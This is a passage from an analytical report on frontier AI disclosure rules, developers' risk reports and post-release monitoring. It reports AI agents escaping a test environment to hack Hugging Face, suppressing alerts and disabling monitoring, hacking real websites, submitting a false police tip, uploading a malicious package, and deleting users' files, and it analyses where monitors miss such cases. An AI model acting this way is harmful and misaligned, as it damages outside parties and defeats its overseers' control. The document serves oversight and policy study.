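A Model Report therefore covers most of the seven items, but it has no entry for a missed criterion, because signatories may go ahead only after finding the risk acceptable. Suppose the invented model's developer treats 99% as an internal target and argues that 95% is acceptable overall. The developer would have to include the 95% in the results but could describe it as satisfactory. Officials would notice the shortfall only if they compared the score with the developer's safety framework, which they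 also receive.

The report is due by the day the model goes on the market, so officials may have no time to read it before the public can use the model. The full report can arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith and the company sends an interim version at once. The interim version must give the reasons for proceeding but need not include the test results, so the AI Office could have the company's conclusion without most of the evidence for up to three weeks.

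For its most capable models, a signatory normally updates the report at least every six months. If it deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its justification, it must finish the update before releasing the change. The AI Office gets each report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public gets a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the signatory can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the safeguards from that summary.

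### What the American state laws add

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies more on publication. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* lists the main duties. A large developer must publish a safety framework, review it every year and publish any changes within 30 days. It must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, and must not lie about catastrophic risks or its compliance with the framework. Every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally.

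According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Developers only have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A developer could tell the public that it does very little and still comply with the publication duty.

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois as sharing a core template. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that large developers can already register there. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit from 2028. The auditor can see unredacted documents, must explain any material departures from the law's requirements and cannot have a financial interest in the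 developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore discount help that an attacker could find in a textbook, but not help that is available only from a competitor's chatbot.

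### Which rules can stop a release

| Rule | When it applies | First incident report due | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | To companies that sign | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes, if the company finds the risk unacceptable |
| California SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | No, but a developer can be liable for breaking its own framework |
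| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Not on grounds of risk |
| Illinois SB 315 | From 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Only if the developer has not filed a disclosure statement |

Under the Illinois provision, from January 2027 a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The Act mainly requires the statement to give details such as the company's names, offices and major owners, although the state's emergency agency can require more. A developer could therefore meet the requirement however dangerous its model was, and would have to stop work on even a harmless model in the state if its statement lapsed.

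California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Goodwin (2025) describes it as a stricter version of the present law, SB 53. The nearest equivalent in SB 53 is the penalty for breaking a published framework, so California can enforce a promise to hold back a dangerous model only if the developer's framework contains one.

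Which document contains a commitment can affect whether breaking it is illegal. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to address SB 53 and the EU Code, but said its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. Anthropic also addresses some legal requirements in separate compliance documents. If a company puts its firmest commitments in a voluntary policy and vaguer ones in the framework it publishes to comply with the law, breaking the firm ones may not violate the law.

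The AI Act is stricter about high-risk systems. Once the postponed rules apply, a provider may not put such a system on the market unless it meets the Act's requirements, which include keeping the remaining risk at an acceptable level.

### When something goes wrong

Disclosures before a release can turn out to be wrong, so the laws also require companies to report serious incidents. Under the EU Code, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm and runs from the day the company learns its model was involved.

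| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

Until the incident is resolved, the company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks. The final report, due within 60 days of resolution, must analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed and any near misses that monitoring had detected. The Code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report.

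Illinois's 72-hour deadline is shorter than most of those in the EU Code, but Illinois requires developers to report fewer incidents. Suppose a criminal uses a hosted model to break into a hospital's computers, and one patient dies. A signatory of the Code would have to report the breach within five days. Illinois probably wouldn't require a report, because its definition covers only harm on a catastrophic scale, deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

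When Illinois does require a report, the first version needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The public can't obtain the report through a freedom-of-information request. The state will publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year, starting by January 2029. A hospital that wants to know whether other hospitals have suffered similar attacks might therefore wait a long time for an answer, and that answer wouldn't name any company.

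### Anthropic's first Risk Report

Anthropic has voluntarily published more about its overall risk than these state laws require. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) covers the whole company instead of a single model and includes models that only its staff use. Under the state laws, most information about internal use goes to officials in confidence.

For each danger, Anthropic describes how the harm could happen, what its models can do and which safeguards it relies on. It also considers both the risk its own systems add and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The second assessment is a useful check on judging each developer only by the risk it adds, because five developers that each raise the risk by 10% can together raise it by 61%.

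Anthropic published its second report in August, and its findings were less reassuring than February's. The blogger Zvi quotes and summarises them in a long commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*.

| Danger | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a misaligned model | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible for known weapons; low, with substantial uncertainty, for new ones | Low but not negligible |

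February's executive summary explains that Anthropic proceeded because it believed the risks were low and that its work to date would "pass a societal cost-benefit test". It expected to pass this test because continuing kept it in a position to do beneficial things. Later sections describe the benefits with examples and weigh them against the risks. The August report's examples include the restricted release of Mythos Preview, support for state safety laws and the publication of risk information.

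It's hard to see how any release could fail the test under this argument. Almost any successful product helps Anthropic stay near the front of the industry, so the same benefit would count in favour of a safe model and a moderately dangerous one. The argument also applies to the company's activities as a whole, so a reader can't tell whether a particular model would have done more good if released three months later with better filters. Zvi credits Anthropic with some of the benefits but points out that the company can't be objective about them.

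### What "low" means

The ratings have no fixed numerical meaning, but Anthropic did give some figures for new biological weapons in August. It put the chance that a given well-resourced group would attempt to develop one at 1% to 10%, and the chance of success at 1% to 10%. If a group succeeded, the chance of the weapon being used within a decade was 5% to 20%. Multiplied together, these give:

lowest: 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1 in 200,000

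highest: 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 1 in 500

Overall estimates ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit about ten such groups. The highest estimate is 400 times the lowest. Zvi thinks several of the inputs are too small, especially the 5% to 20%, given the history of accidental releases. Publishing the steps lets readers criticize individual inputs in this way and recalculate with their own numbers.

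A low probability can still mean a large expected loss. Anthropic notes that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply hundreds of billions of dollars a year in expected damage. It anticipates that a new weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. At the highest estimated probability, about 0.2% a year, the expected damage would be about twice that in the COVID-19 example. "Low" is a surprising description of that total, although Anthropic's models would account for only part of it.

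A risk label given without a figure is also easy to get wrong. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, released on 9 June, called the alignment risk "low" in the executive summary and "very low" in a later section. The company corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June, then raised the rating to "low" less than two months later.

### Why the misalignment rating rose

In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributed the higher rating to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. Some of its models had gained unintended internet access during such tests and hacked real websites. Anthropic did not base the change on finding a model with dangerous goals, and it thought its main arguments probably still supported "very low".

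The delay in discovering the hacking probably damaged Anthropic's case for low risk more than the hacking itself did. Much of that case depends on staff noticing serious misbehaviour. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, the company's own account is that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. If monitoring can miss a model attacking real websites, a lack of reported sabotage is weaker evidence that none occurred.

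The letter also criticizes Anthropic for not giving members of Congress all the information they asked for, and asks when they would receive METR's full findings. The incidents apparently injured nobody, so they would probably not have met Illinois's definition of a critical safety incident even if the law had already been in force.

Zvi would have been inclined to call the risk "medium". He still regards the report as a moderately positive sign, because Anthropic revealed several embarrassing failures that it could have withheld.

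### When the company's own account was wrong

One of those failures undermines the February report. Anthropic had listed real-time filters among its main protections against help with chemical and biological weapons. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that those filters did not run on some contractor traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. That traffic carried an "internal use" flag, which exempted it. Zvi puts the number of people involved at roughly 50,000.

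Readers in February therefore got an inaccurate description of the safeguards, apparently because Anthropic did not know about the gap. The company considered the direct danger small and worried more that it might have made similar mistakes elsewhere. In the August chapter on these weapons, it also retroactively raised February's rating from "very low" to "low". Illinois's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk would not cover an honest and reasonable mistake of this kind, so outsiders would need an audit or a test of the filters to find it.

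Anthropic also disclosed that it had accidentally let models' written reasoning influence the rewards in some training runs. Staff read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but letting it influence rewards can teach a model to write what its graders want to see. The error affected an estimated 0.2% of training episodes for Opus 4.6 and 5.1% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic believes the error substantially reduced how much staff can learn from Mythos Preview's reasoning.

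### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic redacted parts of both reports. The February report's table of contents lists an entire appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]", so readers can't tell what it covers. In the August report, the company removed at least one passage in full. Anthropic gave two reasons for such redactions in an April report on Mythos Preview. The text might help people misuse a model, or it might reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. To apply the second reason, the company has to weigh the public's interest against its own.

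When a developer redacts a document that the law makes it publish, Illinois will require it to describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as it safely can, and to keep the full text for five years. If that rule applied to these voluntary reports, "[Appendix redacted]" would probably not satisfy it.

A few outsiders have seen more than the public has. METR read five passages that were redacted from the public version of the February report, and received a confidential supplement that included an internal review and some monitoring results. Because METR had read the redacted passages, the redactions don't explain why it found the report's evidence on automated research inadequate. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust did not use its power to request an outside review of the August report.

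### How the published documents compare with the list

Anthropic's reports are most complete on safeguards and test results. They occasionally give a criterion, a result and the gap between them. In August, Anthropic described CoBench, which tests how many of the company's past technical problems a model can diagnose. Anthropic thought a model that scored 85% could fully replace its research staff. Its best internal model scored 62.8%, 22.2 percentage points short. Readers can see how close the model came, even if they doubt the test or the 85% threshold.

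Anthropic calls that model Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not plan to release it. An ordinary system card would never have mentioned it, because Anthropic publishes those only when it releases a model.

The reports explain decisions less well. For most dangers, the criterion is a phrase like "significant help", so how far a system falls short of it is a matter of judgement. The launch announcement for Fable 5 covered the conditions of use but not what would reverse the decision to release it. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card for GPT-6 Astra how little Apollo Research's tests had shown. Both companies' policies name the role that accepts the risk, but they don't show whether anyone advised against a particular release.

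Anthropic plans to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The latest appears to be August's, so the next is due by mid-February 2027. Anthropic has since disclosed new information in other documents, such as November's amendment to the share-offering prospectus. The September system card for Fable 5.1 kept the "low" rating for misalignment and placed the model well below the company's human researchers.

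## Whether users and regulators can act on the disclosure

The usual argument for disclosing a residual risk is that users can then protect themselves and outsiders can hold the developer to account. For this to work, the developer has to make the disclosure, and the right people have to receive it, understand it, and have a choice or a power they can use.

Suppose the developer of the invented model tells its business customers that the safeguards stop 95% of attacks instead of 99%, and asks them to check their own users' identities. If half of the customers see the notice, half of those understand it and a fifth of those have the staff to check identities, only 5% of customers will do so. Getting every customer to see the notice would raise that to 10%.

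Even a precise figure can be hard to use. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate its harassment policy, before counting any safeguards outside the model. That is about 466 violations per million outputs. Readers can't tell how many of these the other safeguards would catch, or how serious the rest would be. The target of a harassing message may also never have used the model.

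### What warnings do to users

Several experiments have tested whether people rely less on an AI system once they know it can be wrong. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports large randomised experiments in which ordinary people predicted the outcomes of speed dates, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Participants followed the model more often when they were told it was more accurate, but the effect of the stated accuracy depended on how well they then saw the model perform.

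The wording of a warning also affects how users respond to it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers opened with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less and got more questions right, though they still accepted some of its wrong answers. An impersonal phrase like "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

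A warning can also put people off good advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people logic questions from the American law-school entrance test or asked them to estimate numbers from images. They answered alone, saw a language model's advice, then answered again. The researchers tried a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain passages, and advice that left out the final answer. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice, but people generally got no better at judging when to rely on the model.

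The results give some support to short notices inside the product, but they are much less informative about system cards. The participants saw their warnings while making a decision, whereas a system card is a long document that a user would have to look for. The experiments also concerned mistakes that the user could catch, not attacks by someone else using the same model.

### People who never use the model

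The victims of such attacks have no choice, which is the last item on the list. A hospital can at most improve its defences at its own expense.

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, but Hugging Face could not have learned from a general warning that an attack was coming that week, or how to stop it. The attorney general argues that people who depend on connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from a developer's unsafe experiments.

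Information can help the people an attacker might harm when it is specific and comes with the means to act. Project Glasswing offered both by letting participating software companies use Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws. Most disclosures of residual risk provide neither, so a published shortfall helps these people mainly if someone with power over the developer reads it.

### What outsiders have caught

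Outside readers notice when a disclosure leaves something out. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, with a system card that covered only Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had published capability scores for Pro, including 89.3% on a web-browsing test, but no safety results. They thought Pro was probably the best system in the world for several risky kinds of work, including biological research.

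Mahajan and the co-author found the gap by accident. Mahajan meant to run a biology test on GPT-5.2 Thinking but ran it on the earlier GPT-5.2 Pro instead, spending $6,000 of the co-author's computing budget. The score was surprisingly high, and when they looked for official results to compare it with, there were none, although GPT-5.2 Pro had been on sale since December.

Readers then corrected the post, pointing out that the practice went back at least to o3-pro, an older OpenAI model, and that other people had already complained about it. Pro was also probably the Thinking model with extra software that runs several attempts and picks the best, rather than a separate model. One commenter suggested that OpenAI considers such a system safe if the underlying model is safe. That is reasonable if the original tests allowed for this kind of boost. But OpenAI had run biological tests on the Pro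 version of GPT-5, because extra attempts can raise scores and the model was close to a threshold.

Mahajan and a co-author thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, mostly because OpenAI's filters still applied to it. They could not tell whether OpenAI had tested Pro privately, because outsiders can see that a document is missing but not whether the company ran the tests. They proposed that a team of one to three people run a standard set of tests on every major model released without a proper system card.

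### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, made a more serious accusation in February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said in the system card that this was the first launch it was treating as High in cybersecurity. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold but could not rule it out.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against deception or sabotage by a misaligned model at that level. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. Such a release could have been illegal, because California's SB 53 requires developers to follow their own published frameworks.

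OpenAI replied that the framework requires the extra safeguards only when High cyber capability comes with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the system card. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

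OpenAI was cautious about only one of the two conditions in its own rule. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out. But it relied on stand-in tests to assume that the model lacked long-range autonomy, while admitting that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks independently. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would have had to apply the safeguards.

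A court might accept OpenAI's reading of the framework, so none of this proves a breach. But clarifying a requirement in the document that accompanies a release looks much like rewriting the criterion to fit the model. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public penalty appears to have followed.

The watchdog's next complaint, that OpenAI had not published the risk tiers it promised, was easier to check. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 set out tiers for cyber offence, biological, chemical and similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the company had promised to place each new model in a tier from one to three in all four categories. It then published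 no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project counted at least three violations.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had published assessments of these models under its Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, doesn't assess loss of control. To check compliance, an outsider needs only the promise and the system cards, not technical judgement. But the Midas Project could only complain, because it can't fine OpenAI or compel it to provide the missing ratings.

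### California goes to court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does have that kind of power, and an actual attack prompted him to use it. He announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and an investigative subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on 16 November.

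The suit relies on California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Its title page does not cite SB 53, but SB 53 could still come into the case because the unfair-competition law also covers breaches of other statutes. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experiments under strict control but ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. He wants a court to order changes to the company's practices.

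Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the complaint also draws on OpenAI's own publications. In October, OpenAI had disclosed that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack.

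According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI admitted to his office, rather than in a voluntary publication, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He complains that it otherwise answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are accurate, even a state with subpoena powers has struggled to get a full list of incidents.

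### What the EU AI Office has done

The AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model to test it and require a company to reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

It soon began using the first of these powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, and GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that they went to more than 30 companies. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, roughly one for each company that received a request.

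In October the AI Office sent further requests to OpenAI, about Hugging Face, and to Anthropic, whose models had hacked three outside organisations during tests. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing Euronews, says the office did so because officials had judged the documents the two companies volunteered to be insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

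The inquiries have led to no penalty so far. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson on 6 December as saying that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that formal investigations could open in December or January. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies, because it exempts research and both companies' incidents happened during testing.

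The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. A business that builds a product on someone else's model can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) to report a suspected breach of the Act. At least some customers can therefore act on what they read in a model's documentation or find missing from it.

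Officials also need to be able to check what companies tell them. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three European policy groups argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them. This will take more than better paperwork, because, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out in its analysis of a policy blueprint from OpenAI, comparable transparency reports and outside audits depend on evaluation methods and a pool of certified assessors that do not yet exist.

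### What outside review changed at Anthropic

An expert reviewer can interpret a Risk Report better than most readers. Readers learned from METR's review of the February report that METR's evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion on automated research better than Anthropic's own evidence did.

Decisions that changed because of a review are harder to find. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for automated research, after METR had called this plausible. The timing suggests that METR influenced the announcement, but Anthropic gave other reasons for it. METR had no power to make the company reclassify a model or delay a release.

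### Pressure through other people

Supporters of disclosure can reply that a system card doesn't need many readers to be effective. Few people read a company's accounts, but publishing them still disciplines the company because analysts, lenders and journalists read them. A system card could similarly put pressure on an AI developer through customers, reputation, courts and insurers.

The best example of users acting on a disclosure comes from Anthropic's customers. Anthropic dropped its hidden limits on Fable 5 within two days of disclosing them in the system card, after researchers and developers objected. The disclosure had everything it needed to be effective, because the people affected read the document, understood it at once and could take their business elsewhere. They were also protecting their own work. A hospital worried about cyberattacks can't put the same pressure on Anthropic.

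Reputation is harder to assess. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) turns scattered disclosures into grades that a busy reader can use. For the summer edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and, for five of the companies, survey answers.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
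| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

Of the eight companies graded both times, one improved and four got worse. If bad grades put much pressure on companies, the effect wasn't visible by June, when the institute stopped collecting evidence. The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, despite the criticism this was bound to attract. But the experts weigh the evidence at their own discretion, so a small change in a grade means little. Nobody knows how the companies would have behaved without the index.

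*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked for a tougher version of a law it had once opposed. Embarrassment may have prompted the change, though the attack was far more damaging news than a missed criterion in a system card. OpenAI may also have expected stricter rules anyway and wanted to help write them.

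Courts may prove the most powerful way to act on disclosures. Besides California, at least eight states are suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. Cases like these give companies a reason not to hide known dangers. But California is also using OpenAI's own research against it, which could discourage companies from reporting candidly. The effect on disclosure will depend largely on whether courts count honesty in a company's favour.

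Insurers could in principle charge a developer more for releasing a model that misses a criterion. But they would need a record of past claims to set the price, and hardly any such record exists for catastrophic misuse. They may find it easier to refuse cover altogether, which would put pressure on all developers, including careful ones.

### Evidence that would settle it

A developer could test whether users act on a disclosure by showing a random half of its users a plain notice about a known weakness, then comparing how often the two groups check answers, change settings or stop using the product. The comparison should continue for several months, because people learn to ignore a notice they see every day.

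Testing whether disclosure makes developers fix shortfalls sooner would require a record of every shortfall they know about, with the dates on which staff found, published and fixed it. Illinois's annual audits, due from 2028, could help to supply this record. Comparing published shortfalls with unpublished ones would be misleading, because developers may prefer to publish those they have nearly fixed. A regulator could avoid this problem by taking the shortfalls that would not help an attacker and randomly choosing which to publish immediately and which to hold back for six months. If developers fixed the published ones sooner, the difference could be attributed to disclosure. With only about 20 shortfalls in each group, however, only a large difference could be distinguished from chance.

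Regulators would show that they can act on the disclosure if they read a Model Report, disagreed with the company's reasoning and got the release restricted before anyone was harmed. The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic can't provide that evidence, whatever their outcome, because they began in response to attacks.

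## What monitoring after release detects and what outsiders can check

OpenAI learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it. A developer that releases a model despite an unmet criterion usually promises to find problems itself by monitoring the model in use, and to step in if something goes wrong. That promise gives little assurance unless the developer would notice a problem in time and outsiders can check that it is monitoring the model.

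In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) made an early case for planning before launch how to respond to problems. Their procedure starts with preparation, followed by monitoring.

### Six ways to notice a problem

In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI lists its monitoring methods as classifiers, rules, content review, and manual and automated analysis. Developers also learn about problems from users, outside researchers and public databases of AI incidents.

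| Method | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Automated classifiers | A separate AI system scores each request and answer, and blocks or flags the suspicious ones | New kinds of attack, and harm spread over many requests |
| Sampled review | Staff or another model read a share of the conversations | Everything outside the sample, and subtle cases inside it |
| Account investigation | Investigators piece together what a suspicious user has done | Users who have raised no suspicion, and anything they do with other companies' models |
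| User reports | Customers complain about what the model did | Most misuse, because the customer is the one misusing the model |
| Outside bug reports | Researchers find a weakness and tell the developer | Weaknesses that nobody has looked for or that the finder keeps quiet |
| Incident databases | Compilers collect cases, mostly from the news | Harm that nobody traced to a model or reported |

A case of suspected misuse usually passes through several kinds of monitoring. A classifier scans every conversation, because there are too many for people to read. It blocks the clearest cases and passes the doubtful ones to a stronger model or a person. If this second review confirms misuse, investigators examine the account's other activity and may suspend it. Sampled review is a check on the classifier, because reviewers can find misuse in conversations it let through.

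User reports work best for failures that harm the user directly. GPT-5.6 Sol deleted some users' files and entire databases without their consent, according to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), and people notice that kind of failure quickly. This entry in the OECD's incident database relies on press coverage, and an AI system wrote the explanation of why the case counts as an incident. Developers can learn of a problem from such a database, but not how common it is.

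Developers can't do most of this monitoring for open-weight models. When people run a model on their own computers, its developer has no traffic to scan, no conversations to sample and no accounts to investigate. Companies that host the model for others can monitor their own customers, but an attacker doesn't have to use a host. The developer has to rely on reports from users, researchers and the press.

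### How many cases it takes

Suppose that a developer reviews a share s of its traffic, and that a review catches a real case with probability r. Each case has a chance of s × r of coming to light, so the chance of catching at least one of n cases is:

1 − (1 − sr)ⁿ

If the developer reviews 10% of conversations and its reviewers recognise half of the real cases, sr is 0.05. The invented model from earlier attracts 1,000 serious misuse attempts a year under general access and 100 under vetted access.

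| Release | Attacks that get through in a year | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted users, safeguards stop 95% | 5 | 23% |
| General access, safeguards stop 98% | 20 | 64% |
| General access, safeguards stop 95% | 50 | 92% |

The vetted release is by far the safest of the three, but its developer will probably catch nothing in the first year and could easily mistake that for proof that the safeguards work. A developer facing 50 successful attacks will almost certainly learn that its safeguards can be bypassed, but will catch only two or three of the attackers. On average, the first attack it catches will be the twentieth, which takes nearly five months at roughly one attack a week. Sampling is therefore a decent way to measure how often safeguards fail, but it is unlikely to stop a particular attacker. If a single success would be a catastrophe, n is 1 and the chance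 of catching it is 5%.

The formula holds only if cases are independent, but attackers copy methods that work. Suppose that reviewers can't recognise half of the methods and catch the other half twice as often, so that the average chance of catching an attack is still 0.05. After 20 attacks with one method, the chance of having caught at least one is 44%, compared with 64% if the cases were independent. More attacks with that method can't raise it above 50%.

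Wider coverage can make up for weak detection, though not for types of case that the monitor can't detect at all. If the developer reviews all its traffic but catches only a quarter of the real cases, sr rises to 0.25, and the chance of catching at least one of five cases goes from 23% to 76%. OpenAI chose wide coverage for GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users have the model work with tools, and that this takes significant computing power.

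### What the companies' own monitors missed

The most detailed public evidence on monitoring comes from testing and from use inside AI companies, so it doesn't show what happened after any release. If anything, it probably makes monitoring look more effective than it would be after release, since a developer has full records of its own tests and no customers' privacy to protect.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of model behaviour on real websites, such as exploiting a flaw in a server's software and submitting a sensitive form. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected webpages. On a Philadelphia police site, it submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model not to submit anything destructive, but "the instructions did not rule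 out form submissions", the company said, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the date Anthropic found the tip, and Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) gives the date the police heard about it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the tip |
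|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submitted the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic found it in its test logs | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic told the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic published its report | 83 |

The police called the delay unacceptable. The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic had the whole episode in its logs but took more than ten weeks to find it. The company has turned off live internet access for all internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

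Anthropic also had trouble finding all of the more serious cases, in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a batch that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January.

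Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those, which would have taken a person more than 75 working years at one minute each. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is fairly reassuring, although the search relied on one AI model to judge the behaviour of others.

Anthropic also checked whether its current monitors would have caught the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one of these monitors, a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. The company found that its real-time blockers reliably caught the behaviour. Fable 5's cyber filters would have stopped the three incidents found in July. But a new monitor that reads the model's written reasoning after the event would have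 missed the worst of the three, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. The test was also fairly easy, since Anthropic had built some of the monitors after learning of the incidents.

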